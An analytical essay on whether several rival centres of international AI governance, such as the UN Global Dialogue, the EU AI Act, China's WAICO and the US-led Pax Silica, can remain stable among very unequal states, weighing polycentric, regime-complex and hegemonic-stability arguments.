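# Whether several rival centres of AI governance can be stable among unequally powerful states

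## What a plural order for AI is, and who takes part in it

Several bodies now make, or want to make, international rules for artificial intelligence, and none has authority over the others. The United Nations runs a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI. The European Union has a binding law. China has founded a world organisation based in Shanghai, and the United States leads a coalition on AI supply chains. The states taking part are very unequal. Two of them hold about nine-tenths of the world's measured AI computing power, and most of the rest buy or borrow the technology they use. Governments and scholars disagree about whether such an arrangement can last. A leading state might refuse to tolerate rival bodies or use its lead in AI to make its own position permanent.

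In the summer of 2026 a government could take part in the American, Chinese and UN efforts within about three weeks. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the declaration of Pax Silica, the US-led coalition, in Washington in late June. The UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July. On 16 July Madiyev was in Shanghai, where representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Neither signature ruled out the other, but Kazakhstan was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary dated 22 October 2026 from RUSI, a London defence institute.

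This may show that rival bodies can coexist, since a state joined two of them and kept its place in both. Or the bodies may have been too new to object to the state's dual membership.

### Centres, orders and regime complexes

A governance centre is a body or state that makes rules or standards for AI which others follow, and that decides without another body's permission. This excludes a conference that issues no rules, however many governments attend, and an office that only applies decisions made by a ministry elsewhere.

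A single state can be a centre of AI governance without founding an international body. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and also considered an alternative, in which a state regulates at home and the effects spread abroad. Export controls on chips have a direct effect, because foreign buyers must meet the exporting government's conditions. The effect can also be indirect, when companies find it cheaper to follow one large market's rules everywhere than to build separate products. Lawyers speak of a Brussels Effect, a California Effect and a Beijing Effect. The United States, China and the EU can therefore each act as a centre, whatever organisations they also join or lead.

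A plural order is an arrangement in which several governance centres operate at once and none has final authority over the rest. A related term in international relations is regime complex, a set of partly overlapping international institutions that govern one subject with no hierarchy among them. The two usually go together, but the number of institutions is a poor measure of pluralism because a regime complex can exist without a plural order. If a dozen institutions shared the subject of AI and one government quietly wrote the rules for all of them, they would formally be a regime complex but hardly a plural order, since only one centre would decide anything.

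### Four tests of stability

A plural order is stable if it passes four tests.

1. Its centres keep existing. This is the easiest test, since governments seldom bother to close an international organisation. The League of Nations dissolved only in 1946, years after it had ceased to matter.
2. They keep deciding for themselves. A centre can retain its building, staff and budget while copying its rules from a stronger one.
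3. They keep their members' compliance, including with rules that cost the members something.
4. They survive a shift in power or a crisis, such as a new state taking the lead in AI, or a serious accident.

States can easily comply with a centre that requires little of them. The UN's forum is a dialogue that sets no rules for states to break, so it will pass the compliance test, but this will show little. The newest bodies have not had time to show whether they can survive a shock. Pax Silica is a year old, and WAICO is still preparing to operate. Any judgement about how they would fare in a crisis must rely on theory and the record of older institutions.

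A stable order can also be a bad one. It could pass all four tests while every centre in it permits the same dangerous systems, or while the centres lower their standards to compete for members. It might even last because it requires so little of its members. An arrangement that governs well for five years and then collapses may do more good than a weak one that lasts for fifty. Evidence about whether a plural order can last therefore does not settle whether it is desirable.

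### Two refusals

A government that says no to international AI governance may mean either of two things, and commentary often runs them together.

A state may refuse to submit to a world authority, and so not let a UN agency or anyone else license its models, inspect its data centres or set limits for its companies. Or it may refuse to let other states follow a rival centre, and so threaten, penalise or cut off those that do. Only the second refusal rejects pluralism. The first is compatible with a plural order and in a sense defines it, since no centre in such an order has final authority and each has therefore declined to submit to another. A government that stays away from the talks in Geneva, votes against every UN resolution on AI and lets its neighbours sign what they please is uncooperative but still pluralist.

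Conversely, a government can praise multilateral cooperation and attend every meeting but still reject pluralism, if it makes loans, chips or market access conditional on its partners staying out of another power's organisation. Its treatment of third states is therefore a better guide to whether it accepts pluralism than its speeches are, and the same test applies to the United States and China.

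Ordinary competition is compatible with a plural order. A centre may recruit members, offer cheaper technology or argue that a rival's rules are bad, and a supplier may put conditions on its own goods. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reported that ten countries in the Pax Silica initiative, including the US, India, Japan and the UAE, agreed in November to step up efforts against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. This agreement concerns where the technology goes. It would become incompatible with pluralism if a signatory lost its supply for adopting a rival centre's standards at home.

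For a state with only one supplier, though, the difference can be small. *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from Азаттык Азия, a Russian-language service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, refers to reports that Kazakhstan now faces requests to choose between the two blocs. Such requests are competition if they only invite a state to prefer one partner, but they would be coercion if they came with a penalty for keeping the other.

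### The bodies as of December 2026

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes a paradox in which hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles existed by mid-2025, but only a few states took an active and continuous part in the most significant ones. Several new bodies have started work or gathered members since then. The main institutions, old and new, are listed below.

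| Body or process | Date | Members | Legal force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Created 2025; first report July 2026 | 40 independent experts | None; advisory | Evidence on opportunities, risks and impacts |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First session July 2026 | Open to all 193 UN members | None; a forum | All non-military AI governance |
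| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; duties begin in stages | 27 EU states | Binding law, with fines | AI systems by level of risk; general-purpose models |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | European and other states; the EU, UK and US among the first signers | Binding on states that ratify | Human rights, democracy, rule of law |
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised 2024 | OECD members and other adherents | Non-binding recommendation | Principles for trustworthy AI |
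| G7 Hiroshima Process | 2023 | G7 states and the EU | Voluntary code | Conduct of advanced AI developers |
| Network of national AI safety institutes | First met November 2024 | Nine founding states and the EU | None; technical cooperation | Testing and evaluation of models |
| AI summit series | Since November 2023; New Delhi in February 2026 | Whoever the host invites | Non-binding declarations | Safety at first, later economic uses as well |
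| WAICO | Agreement signed July 2026 | 38 founding members | Treaty; not yet fully operational | Cooperation, capacity-building, governance |
| Pax Silica | Launched December 2025 | 25 signatories of its main declaration | Political declaration | Supply chains for chips, minerals, energy and AI |

Only some of the entries in the table are governance centres in the strict sense. The EU, which made the AI Act, is the clearest example because it makes binding rules and applies them to foreign companies that sell in its market. The UN panel and the Dialogue make no rules. The OECD's recommendation is not binding, but the EU modelled the AI Act's definition of an AI system on the OECD's. Because others followed its standard voluntarily, the OECD counts as a centre even without legal force, though a modest one.

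WAICO has a treaty and members but little activity so far. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists 10 African and 12 Asian countries among the first 29 signatories, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Eight more governments (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica) signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Chinese lawmakers ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* reports that there were 38 founding members by then and that China was the first to approve the agreement. Signing takes less time than ratifying,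 so the number of signatories is not yet much evidence of commitment.

Pax Silica has grown in a different way. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology-policy institute, shows seven signatories in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. By August, 35 had also signed a further text, the AI Opportunity Statement, which extended the coalition's work from supply chains into regulation. Its signatories commit to pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This commitment makes Pax Silica a possible governance centre as well as a group of buyers and sellers.

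The memberships overlap unevenly. The EU, a centre with its own law, joined an American-led coalition on 25 June 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke in Shanghai the day after the WAICO signing, which suggests that he did not see the organisation as an unwelcome competitor. In October, however, only one country belonged to both the American and the Chinese initiative, although the members of both all meet at the UN.

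### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

The UN's part began in August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus, providing for both the scientific panel and the Dialogue. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, describes the Dialogue as the first universal forum on AI governance with a mandate from the Assembly. More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended it in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. (On the opening day, Chinese media expected about 1,500 delegates.) Earlier work had mostly taken place in national capitals or in select groups such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD. The Dialogue operates alongside these and gives their members, and everyone outside them, a place to compare and debate their approaches.

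Nobody was likely to oppose the meeting's agenda or the statements made there. 每经网's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), a Chinese business-news item, lists four themes: opportunities and impacts, capacity-building and the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. The scientific panel presented its report, which 40 experts had prepared over three months. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants called for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance, and that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said AI was too consequential for a few to shape.

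The written statements are more informative because the governments disagreed in them. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, the large bloc of developing countries. Japan and Türkiye also left out human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to rest on international human rights law. Japan and Australia were both founding signatories of Pax Silica but differed on this point, so the split does not follow the line between the American and Chinese camps. This suggests that the camps are not yet solid blocs with a common view of how to govern AI.

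Most delegations wanted access to the technology and the capacity to govern it. They offered less on security. Many called for coordination, but the same analysis found very little in the statements about a forum that could keep AI development from endangering peace. The body with the widest membership has therefore made the least progress on the danger for which the strongest states are most needed, and this may be part of the reason it is popular. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

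### How unequal the participants are

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, but AI computing power is concentrated in two countries. Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the United States' share of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. (GPU clusters are large groups of processors that work together to train and run AI models.) The EU, Japan, India, the Gulf states and some 150 other countries share the remaining tenth. The development of leading models is just as concentrated. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three.

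These counts are old for this field, and data centre construction has continued since, so they are a better guide to orders of magnitude than to today's exact shares. But no plausible revision would show that the participants are equals, or that a typical member of WAICO or the Geneva Dialogue produces frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

Chip production distributes leverage differently. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. So a few small economies control chokepoints that much larger ones do not. Taiwan, the most important of them, has no seat at the UN and so no delegation of its own at the Dialogue.

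Much of this capacity belongs to companies. Segal compares more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024 with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, and names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation. Such firms could write technical and safety standards before any government does, or cut a weaker state off from models and data in a dispute over taxes. In this they resemble governance centres, but they have trouble meeting the other half of the definition because they need their home government's permission for a good deal, including exporting what they make. The balance of power between companies and government is unsettled even in Washington, where the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a contest among states,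 companies mostly add to the power of their home country.

Unequal access to hardware also leads to unequal influence over the rules. Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, argued in Geneva that because infrastructure and frontier models are so unevenly spread, countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity for technical assessment, security audits and standard-setting (王 and 陈, 2026, *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, a Xinhua report). He added that the rise of AI agents has widened the gap. His proposed remedies, open-source models and Chinese capacity-building through the UN, suit China well, but his diagnosis still holds. A government that cannot test a model must rely on others' claims about what it can do, and a state without engineers to draft standards gains less from a vote on them.

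Kazakhstan shows what the figures mean in practice, and it is far from the worst placed. It has a ministry for AI, a national AI law and a plan for a $10 billion data centre with 100,000 GPUs. But its two flagship Kazakh-language models are built on weights (trained parameters) that the American company Meta published. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and according to RUSI, the first started late because Kazakhstan was waiting for an American export licence.

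## The case that many governance bodies can coexist and last

People who expect many governance bodies to coexist and last accept that countries such as Kazakhstan depend on others for chips and models. They argue that governance can remain stable without a central authority, and that even very unequal states have reasons to maintain many institutions. Most of their theory predates modern AI and comes from studies of climate treaties, trade and American cities.

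### Polycentric governance

In the 1950s many scholars thought the government of American and European metropolitan areas was chaotic, because so many authorities of different sizes operated in each. In 1961 a group of political scientists replied that such an area could work as a system. They called these areas polycentric, meaning that they had many formally independent centres of decision-making. The political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues later tested the idea on police forces (Ostrom 2010, *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*). They never found a large department that gave citizens better direct service than the smaller departments in the same metropolitan area. A further study of 80 metropolitan areas showed that two departments rarely duplicated a service for the same people. The most efficient departments also achieved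 more with the same resources in areas that had many departments.

Ostrom applied this idea to climate change. Field studies and laboratory experiments had contradicted the conventional theory of collective action, which predicts that nobody will make a sacrifice that mostly benefits others unless an outside authority forces them to. Many small and medium-sized groups cooperated without being forced, especially where members could earn a reputation for being trustworthy and reciprocate each other's efforts. Independent units could also watch one another, experiment and copy what worked. Ostrom still thought a global treaty was necessary, but argued that doing nothing until there was one would be the riskiest course for everyone.

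Rival AI powers are in a very different position from police departments. American cities can take their disputes to a court or a state legislature, and the 1961 definition lists being able to turn to central mechanisms among the things that can make a polycentric area coherent. The United States and China have no such court above them. Ostrom's evidence of cooperation also comes mostly from small and medium-sized groups, and she acknowledged that the global commons is far larger. Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance*, note that people often assume polycentric governance is effective.

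### Regime complexes

In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor studied how overlapping international institutions governed the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes. For most of history anyone could use these freely, but during the twentieth century governments turned them into property. At least five sets of international arrangements dealt with parts of this change, including a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's food agency, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the biodiversity convention, and none ranked above the others.

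The rules often conflicted. Raustiala and Victor expected negotiators to cope by adding clauses that set the boundaries between agreements and by writing broad rules that could be read in several ways. Governments would then work out solutions in practice and later rewrite the formal rules to match. By the late 1990s most states had converged on property rights, although some conflicts persisted and rich and poor countries still disagreed about how to share the profits. The case suggests that overlapping bodies can coexist for a long time even when their rules conflict.

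In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), Victor and the political scientist Robert Keohane expected a single comprehensive institution only where nearly all the most powerful states wanted much the same thing. Elsewhere they expected a regime complex, for three reasons. Climate change is many problems, which need different tools. States with similar interests form clubs and keep the benefits for members. Countries also start to act at different times, and those that act early build institutions that suit them and then resist rebuilding them.

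They also thought a complex had advantages over any comprehensive treaty that states would sign. Different groups of states could accept different obligations, and rules could change at different speeds. A single institution, by contrast, had trouble correcting its mistakes. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds of the credits from the Kyoto Protocol's main carbon-offset scheme did not represent real cuts in emissions, yet governments found it very hard to fix within the UN process. Kazakhstan spent more than a decade trying to join the countries with binding targets so that it could trade in carbon markets, but the procedures kept it out.

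This is a modest defence of pluralism. In a London lecture, also called *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane (2010) described regime complexes as "the best we can do under present political circumstances", but inferior to an ideal comprehensive regime. Keohane and Victor set six criteria for a good complex. One of them, sustainability, is close to stability as defined above, because only a large shock would destroy a sustainable complex. They rated the Kyoto-era complex, the theory's central case, poorly on all six criteria, and said that the dissatisfaction of one powerful state, the United States, threatened its sustainability.

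### Why institutions outlast the power that built them

Many scholars in the 1970s and 1980s believed that international economic order needed one dominant state, and worried about what would follow American decline. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argued that international regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so they may survive a change in the balance of power even if states could not have created them under the new conditions.

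A government will help to found an institution only if it expects benefits that cover both the running costs and the effort of building it. Once the institution exists, that effort has already been spent, so the benefits need only exceed the running costs. Under some conditions, therefore, members have no reason to leave an institution that no government would now help to found.

The benefits come in several forms:

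- **Cheaper bargaining.** A standing forum with settled procedures saves governments from arranging each negotiation afresh. It also lets them trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another.
- **Information.** Reports and regular meetings show governments what others are doing, which makes them less afraid of being cheated.
- **Reputation.** A state that breaks an agreement will find its partners warier next time, and an institution makes breaches easier to see.

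Keohane (1982) argued in *The demand for international regimes* that a regime that supplies good information creates demand for its own continuation, even after the dominance that produced it has ended.

Keohane's argument implies that the older AI bodies are more likely to last than the new ones. The OECD and the UN have staff, procedures and decades of records that would be hard to replace. WAICO and Pax Silica have had little time to build up anything their members would miss. The argument is better at explaining why institutions survive than whether they keep making their own decisions.

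### How the parts would hold together

Put together, these theories describe a process with several steps, and some of it is already visible in AI.

Governance bodies begin by specialising. The UN panel assesses evidence, the EU makes binding law, and Pax Silica began with supply chains. Institutions that do different work have less reason to displace one another. But the division of labour is already becoming less clear, because Pax Silica has moved into regulation and WAICO also covers governance.

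Overlapping memberships connect the bodies, because a government that belongs to two of them has an interest in avoiding contradictory duties and can carry ideas from one to the other. This link is strong among Western-led institutions, but as of October 2026 Kazakhstan was the only country that belonged to both the American and Chinese initiatives.

Rules also spread as governance bodies copy one another. *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution paper by Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), describes two cases where this happened although nobody had the authority to order it. In 2016 Japan proposed that the G7 study AI. The G7 passed the project to the OECD, which adopted its principles in 2019, and the G20 then based a declaration on them. After ChatGPT's release, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, the G7 turned these into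 a code of conduct in late 2023, and the OECD built a system for companies to report on how they were applying it. About fifty governments outside the G7 joined a group supporting the code.

Compliance is harder to arrange without a central authority. Keohane and Victor describe two ways of getting it. In a small group, members can watch one another and retaliate against cheats, as the few countries in the North Pacific fur seal treaty did. States that control something valuable can also deny access to those who break the rules. Compliance with rules on oil pollution at sea rose sharply once major ports could turn away offending ships. The EU's AI Act similarly uses access to the EU market to enforce its rules. But exclusion works only when others want access, so it gives strong centres much more power to enforce rules than weak ones.

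Finally, when one body fails, others remain. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and negotiations moved to the OECD. A smaller body, the Global Partnership on AI, launched in 2020 with 15 members and grew to 29, but never became the authoritative source of scientific advice that its founders had wanted. In 2024 it merged much of its work with the OECD's. The UN created a scientific panel on AI in 2025. The strongest state's veto thus delayed the idea for several years but did not end it. Because AI develops so quickly, though, a delay that long is a serious drawback.

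### The arguments for and against one central body

Before most of today's AI governance bodies existed, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined what the history of other institutions implied for AI governance in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* Of the six considerations they weighed, two favour a central body, two favour many bodies and two could go either way.

| Consideration | Favours | Historical example |
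|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Environmental negotiators avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the WTO |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements multiplied the costs of travel, reporting and staff |
| Slowness and brittleness | Many bodies | In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree a 26% tariff cut; from 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree 38% |
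| Breadth against depth | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Either | Rich states moved intellectual property rules to the WTO over poorer states' protests; campaigners changed forum to get a landmine ban |
| Policy coordination | Either | Separate trade agreements gradually coalesced into the WTO, but this took decades |

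Forum shopping means taking an issue to the institution most likely to give the result one wants. It can restart a stalled negotiation or help a government escape a demanding one.

Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central institution with a manageable subject could be beneficial, and they did not conclude that many bodies were better. But they warned that locking in a bad central institution might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". A central body that survives but achieves little can obstruct better efforts. Lobbyists also need to capture only one institution. If the body fails publicly, governments may distrust the next proposal. A decentralised system would fail as badly only if all its parts broke down at once.

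They recognised that capture is also a risk with many bodies, because powerful states and companies can afford to send people to every forum and poor states cannot. They also doubted that structure was the main problem. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank are strong central institutions, but they had American support from the start and may simply have reflected American power. If the leading AI states do not want to be governed, changing the number of governance bodies will not persuade them.

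Cihon and colleagues correctly forecast that fragmentation would persist. They suggested judging it by whether the bodies had conflicting rules, coordinated with each other and filled gaps. By late 2026 the record was mixed. The OECD and the Global Partnership had combined their work, and the UN had filled the gap in scientific advice, but the gap on security remained.

### The Carnegie and Brookings proposals

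By 2024 the debate had moved from whether there should be many bodies to how they should fit together. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the work into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and promoting collective security. Different institutions, with different members, would perform each function. The paper argued on practical grounds that some tasks need every country to take part while others need only a few capable ones, and that progress need not wait for treaties that states might never ratify.

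The paper also examined the institutions that others had proposed as models. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce a full assessment, by which time a report on AI would be useless. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors a narrow set of materials that are hard to obtain, whereas most AI technology spreads easily. The paper treated cyberspace as a warning, because discord among major powers had led to extreme fragmentation there.

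The Carnegie Endowment's forecasts have held up fairly well, including the pessimistic ones. It expected a scientific body to come first, because that task was more technical than political, and the UN panel has already reported. It expected security to be the hardest function, and the Geneva statements support that. It also feared that China might answer Western coalitions with its own, producing rival groups of states committed to competing values or interests. Pax Silica and WAICO look much like such groups, although it is not yet clear that they will force states to choose between them.

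Kerry and colleagues were more enthusiastic about having many bodies. Their Brookings paper of February 2025 compared AI governance to the internet, a network of networks that has no central governing body and can reroute traffic if one hub fails. They argued that redundant efforts would serve as natural experiments, and that small groups such as the G7 could act quickly and share the results with others. They thought it was too early to consolidate governance of a technology whose capabilities still surprised its developers.

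One weakness in the comparison is that internet traffic can take another path only because all the networks use the same technical protocols. Governments have no equivalent for AI, although nearly every declaration agrees on broad words such as "trustworthy" and "safe". The network of AI governance bodies has kept growing since February 2025, but not as Kerry and colleagues described. The next large American initiative, Pax Silica, began as a separate coalition, and China founded WAICO. Because these new hubs hardly overlap, much more of the political contact between them goes through the UN than it would in a truly distributed network.

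### The Cambridge study of regional forums

*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a University of Cambridge study, examined 327 documents on AI from organisations that attract less attention than Washington, Beijing or Brussels. The documents date from 2015 to 2024, with 72 from APEC (the Asia-Pacific economic forum), 85 from ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states), 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. The researchers used a large language model to help sort the texts by theme, checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand, and then mapped how the themes were connected.

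APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20 all gave priority to the same ten themes, including the digital economy, education and skills, work, gender equality, and climate policy, but they proposed different ways to address them. On biased algorithms, for example, APEC relied on supervised trials of new products and policies, ASEAN on fairness safeguards when systems enter use, the African Union on datasets that represent African cultures, and the G20 on data from varied languages and cultures. Turobov and colleagues call this functional equivalence, meaning that different institutions can use different tools to achieve similar results. They conclude that rules can work together without being identical.

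If proponents of coexistence are right, several centres of governance are easier to sustain than talk of an AI race suggests. A centre could protect its own members without defeating its rivals' rules, and a company could satisfy several sets of rules that required the same outcome. ASEAN already works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives so that no single power dominates.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, however. The documents, which include press releases, record what the forums declared. They establish that the aims are similar but not that the results are, since they cannot show whether any algorithm became less biased. The different approaches also do not all look equivalent. The African Union asserts sovereignty over data, while APEC promotes its flow across borders. Both may be sensible responses to local conditions, as Turobov and colleagues argue, but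 they lead to opposite answers for a company that wants to move data out of a country.

The study is also weaker evidence of independence from the great powers than its framing implies. It describes these forums as representing 62 per cent of world GDP, but that is APEC's share, and both APEC and the G20 include the United States and China. The documents end in 2024, before Pax Silica or WAICO existed, so they show that states could agree on broad aims when nobody was asking them to pick a side.

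### What the strongest states would have to prefer

Every version of this case depends on the strongest states gaining more from tolerating other centres than from breaking them.

Many governance bodies might coexist and last because a state that wrecks an institution loses the information and easier bargaining it provided. It may also lose customers. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the United States and the Soviet Union could attach strict conditions to civilian nuclear technology because buyers had no alternative supplier. In AI, strict Western conditions could push countries towards China, and strict Chinese conditions could push them towards the West, so both powers have reason not to punish a country for following the other's rules. A strong state can also get much of what it wants by choosing among forums, which is why some critics think that having many of them mainly serves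 the powerful.

Climate policy offers a precedent for several centres of governance coexisting. After the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the Bush administration set up a six-country partnership on clean technology that included China and India, and later a larger forum of major emitters. Europe and Japan carried on with Kyoto.

But tolerance was easy in that case, because other countries' emission cuts did the United States no harm and some good. AI is different if a leading state believes that a rival centre helps a competitor to catch up, or that its own lead could soon become permanent. A government that expects to need fewer partners gains less from future bargains and a good reputation. Even Kerry and colleagues, who have great confidence in networks, make an exception for military AI, where they think no broader consensus is possible unless the United States and China agree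 first.

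## The case that order needs one leading power

Some scholars doubt that shared information and overlapping memberships are enough to hold an international order together. According to hegemonic stability theory, an open, rule-based order needs one dominant state, or hegemon, to supply and enforce its rules. The US government thinks other countries do best when America leads in AI, but it does not want to supply the common rules that a hegemon would provide under the theory.

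### Why one state would pay for everyone

The theory grew out of two periods when trade and finance were unusually open: the late nineteenth century, when Britain dominated the world economy, and the mid-twentieth, when the United States did. The Great Depression came in between. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that it was so deep and long because no country was acting as a stabiliser. A stabiliser had to keep its market open to goods that others could not sell elsewhere, go on lending abroad in bad times and provide cash in a panic. Britain had done this before the First World War but could no longer afford to. The United States could afford it but was unwilling, and raised its tariffs in 1930.

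Kindleberger's explanation relies on the idea of a public good, which people can enjoy without paying for it and without leaving less for others. A small trading country benefits from a stable world economy even if it does nothing to maintain it. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride on the others, and if they all do, nobody supplies the good. A very large state may be an exception, because its own share of the benefit can exceed the whole cost.

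The political scientist Stephen Krasner gave the leader a more selfish motive in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976). In his account, open trade makes a large state richer and gives it power over its small partners, since closing the border would hurt them much more. Krasner found that the theory fitted only some periods of tariffs and trade since the early nineteenth century. Trade became more open before 1914 although Britain was declining, and the United States did not open the world economy between the wars although it was already the strongest state.

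Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) explained how such orders end. A dominant state writes rules that suit it and pays to defend them, but the cost tends to rise while the state's technology spreads to rivals. Eventually a rising state wants different rules, and in the past a major war has usually decided whose rules prevailed. If Gilpin is right, an order that depends on a leader is most at risk during a shift in power, the last of the four tests of stability.

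Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished two versions of the theory. In one, a benevolent leader provides the public good and lets smaller states free-ride. In the other, a coercive leader makes them contribute, much as a government collects taxes. Smaller states may still gain if the order is worth more to them than what they contribute, but the coercive leader can take most of the gain. Other critics thought a rational hegemon would exploit its partners. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that concern for its long-run reputation could restrain a hegemon.

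### Whether a small group can replace the leader

Both versions assume that the order is a public good and that states cannot act together to supply it. Snidal thought the second assumption was likely to fail. When no single state gains enough from the good to supply it alone, a few large states may gain enough to supply it jointly, and each has a reason to contribute if it knows the good will disappear otherwise.

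In an invented example, a system for monitoring dangerous AI development costs 60 and brings four states benefits worth 100, of which A, the largest state, receives 50, B 25, C 15 and D 10. A will not pay alone, because it would spend 60 to gain 50. But A and B together gain 75, so both come out ahead if A pays between 35 and 50 and B pays the rest. If A is strong enough, it can instead charge everyone. The table shows what each state gains after paying its share.

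| State | Benefit | A pays all 60 | A pays 40 and B pays 20 | A pays 20 and charges B 20, C 12 and D 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −10 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 15 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |

The four states gain 40 in total under each arrangement, and only the division differs. Even when A charges them, B, C and D do slightly better than they would without monitoring, so a coercive order can keep its members. A also gains three times as much from coercion as from sharing the cost with B. A small group of equals is therefore most likely where the strongest state cannot coerce the others, or thinks that trying would not be worth it.

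B and C also each have a reason to hold back in the hope that the other will contribute. A and C together gain 65, for example, so they could manage without B. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of joint leadership by great powers, argues that such a group needs more than power and global interests to work. It also needs an institution that shapes its members' behaviour, since otherwise they will distrust one another and break agreements when it suits them. Keohane makes a similar argument about why states value institutions.

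More seriously, no group can pay for monitoring without A, because the other three states together gain only 50, which is less than the cost. Snidal's argument shows that no single state has to pay the whole cost, but when benefits are this unequal, the strongest state can still prevent monitoring by staying out.

Snidal also used simple models to argue that a hegemon's decline could leave states better off as a group, with the gains more fairly shared. The example cannot show this, because its monitoring is all or nothing. If states could choose how much monitoring to buy, A alone would stop when another unit cost more than it was worth to A. A and B together would buy more, because they would count the benefit to both. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) agreed that cooperation could survive a hegemon's decline, but they thought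 Snidal had defended the point badly and proposed a different model.

### The American case in officials' own words

American officials argue mainly from competition and national sovereignty. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with a statement by President Trump that the United States must achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan treats AI as a race that America must win, like the space race, and links winning to control over the rules. Asia Times quoted its claim that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards".

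The US administration prefers spreading its own AI standards to negotiating shared ones. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the White House believed that many international efforts favoured burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that China had growing influence over these efforts. An executive order in July 2025 therefore sought to have other countries adopt American technology, standards and governance models together.

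Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented this policy abroad. In August, he described to Asia-Pacific ministers a plan for America to remain the leader and be "the global partner of choice" (*Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, 2025). He was blunter at the UN Security Council on 24 September, where he said "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" and also rejected global governance of AI (transcript in United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025).

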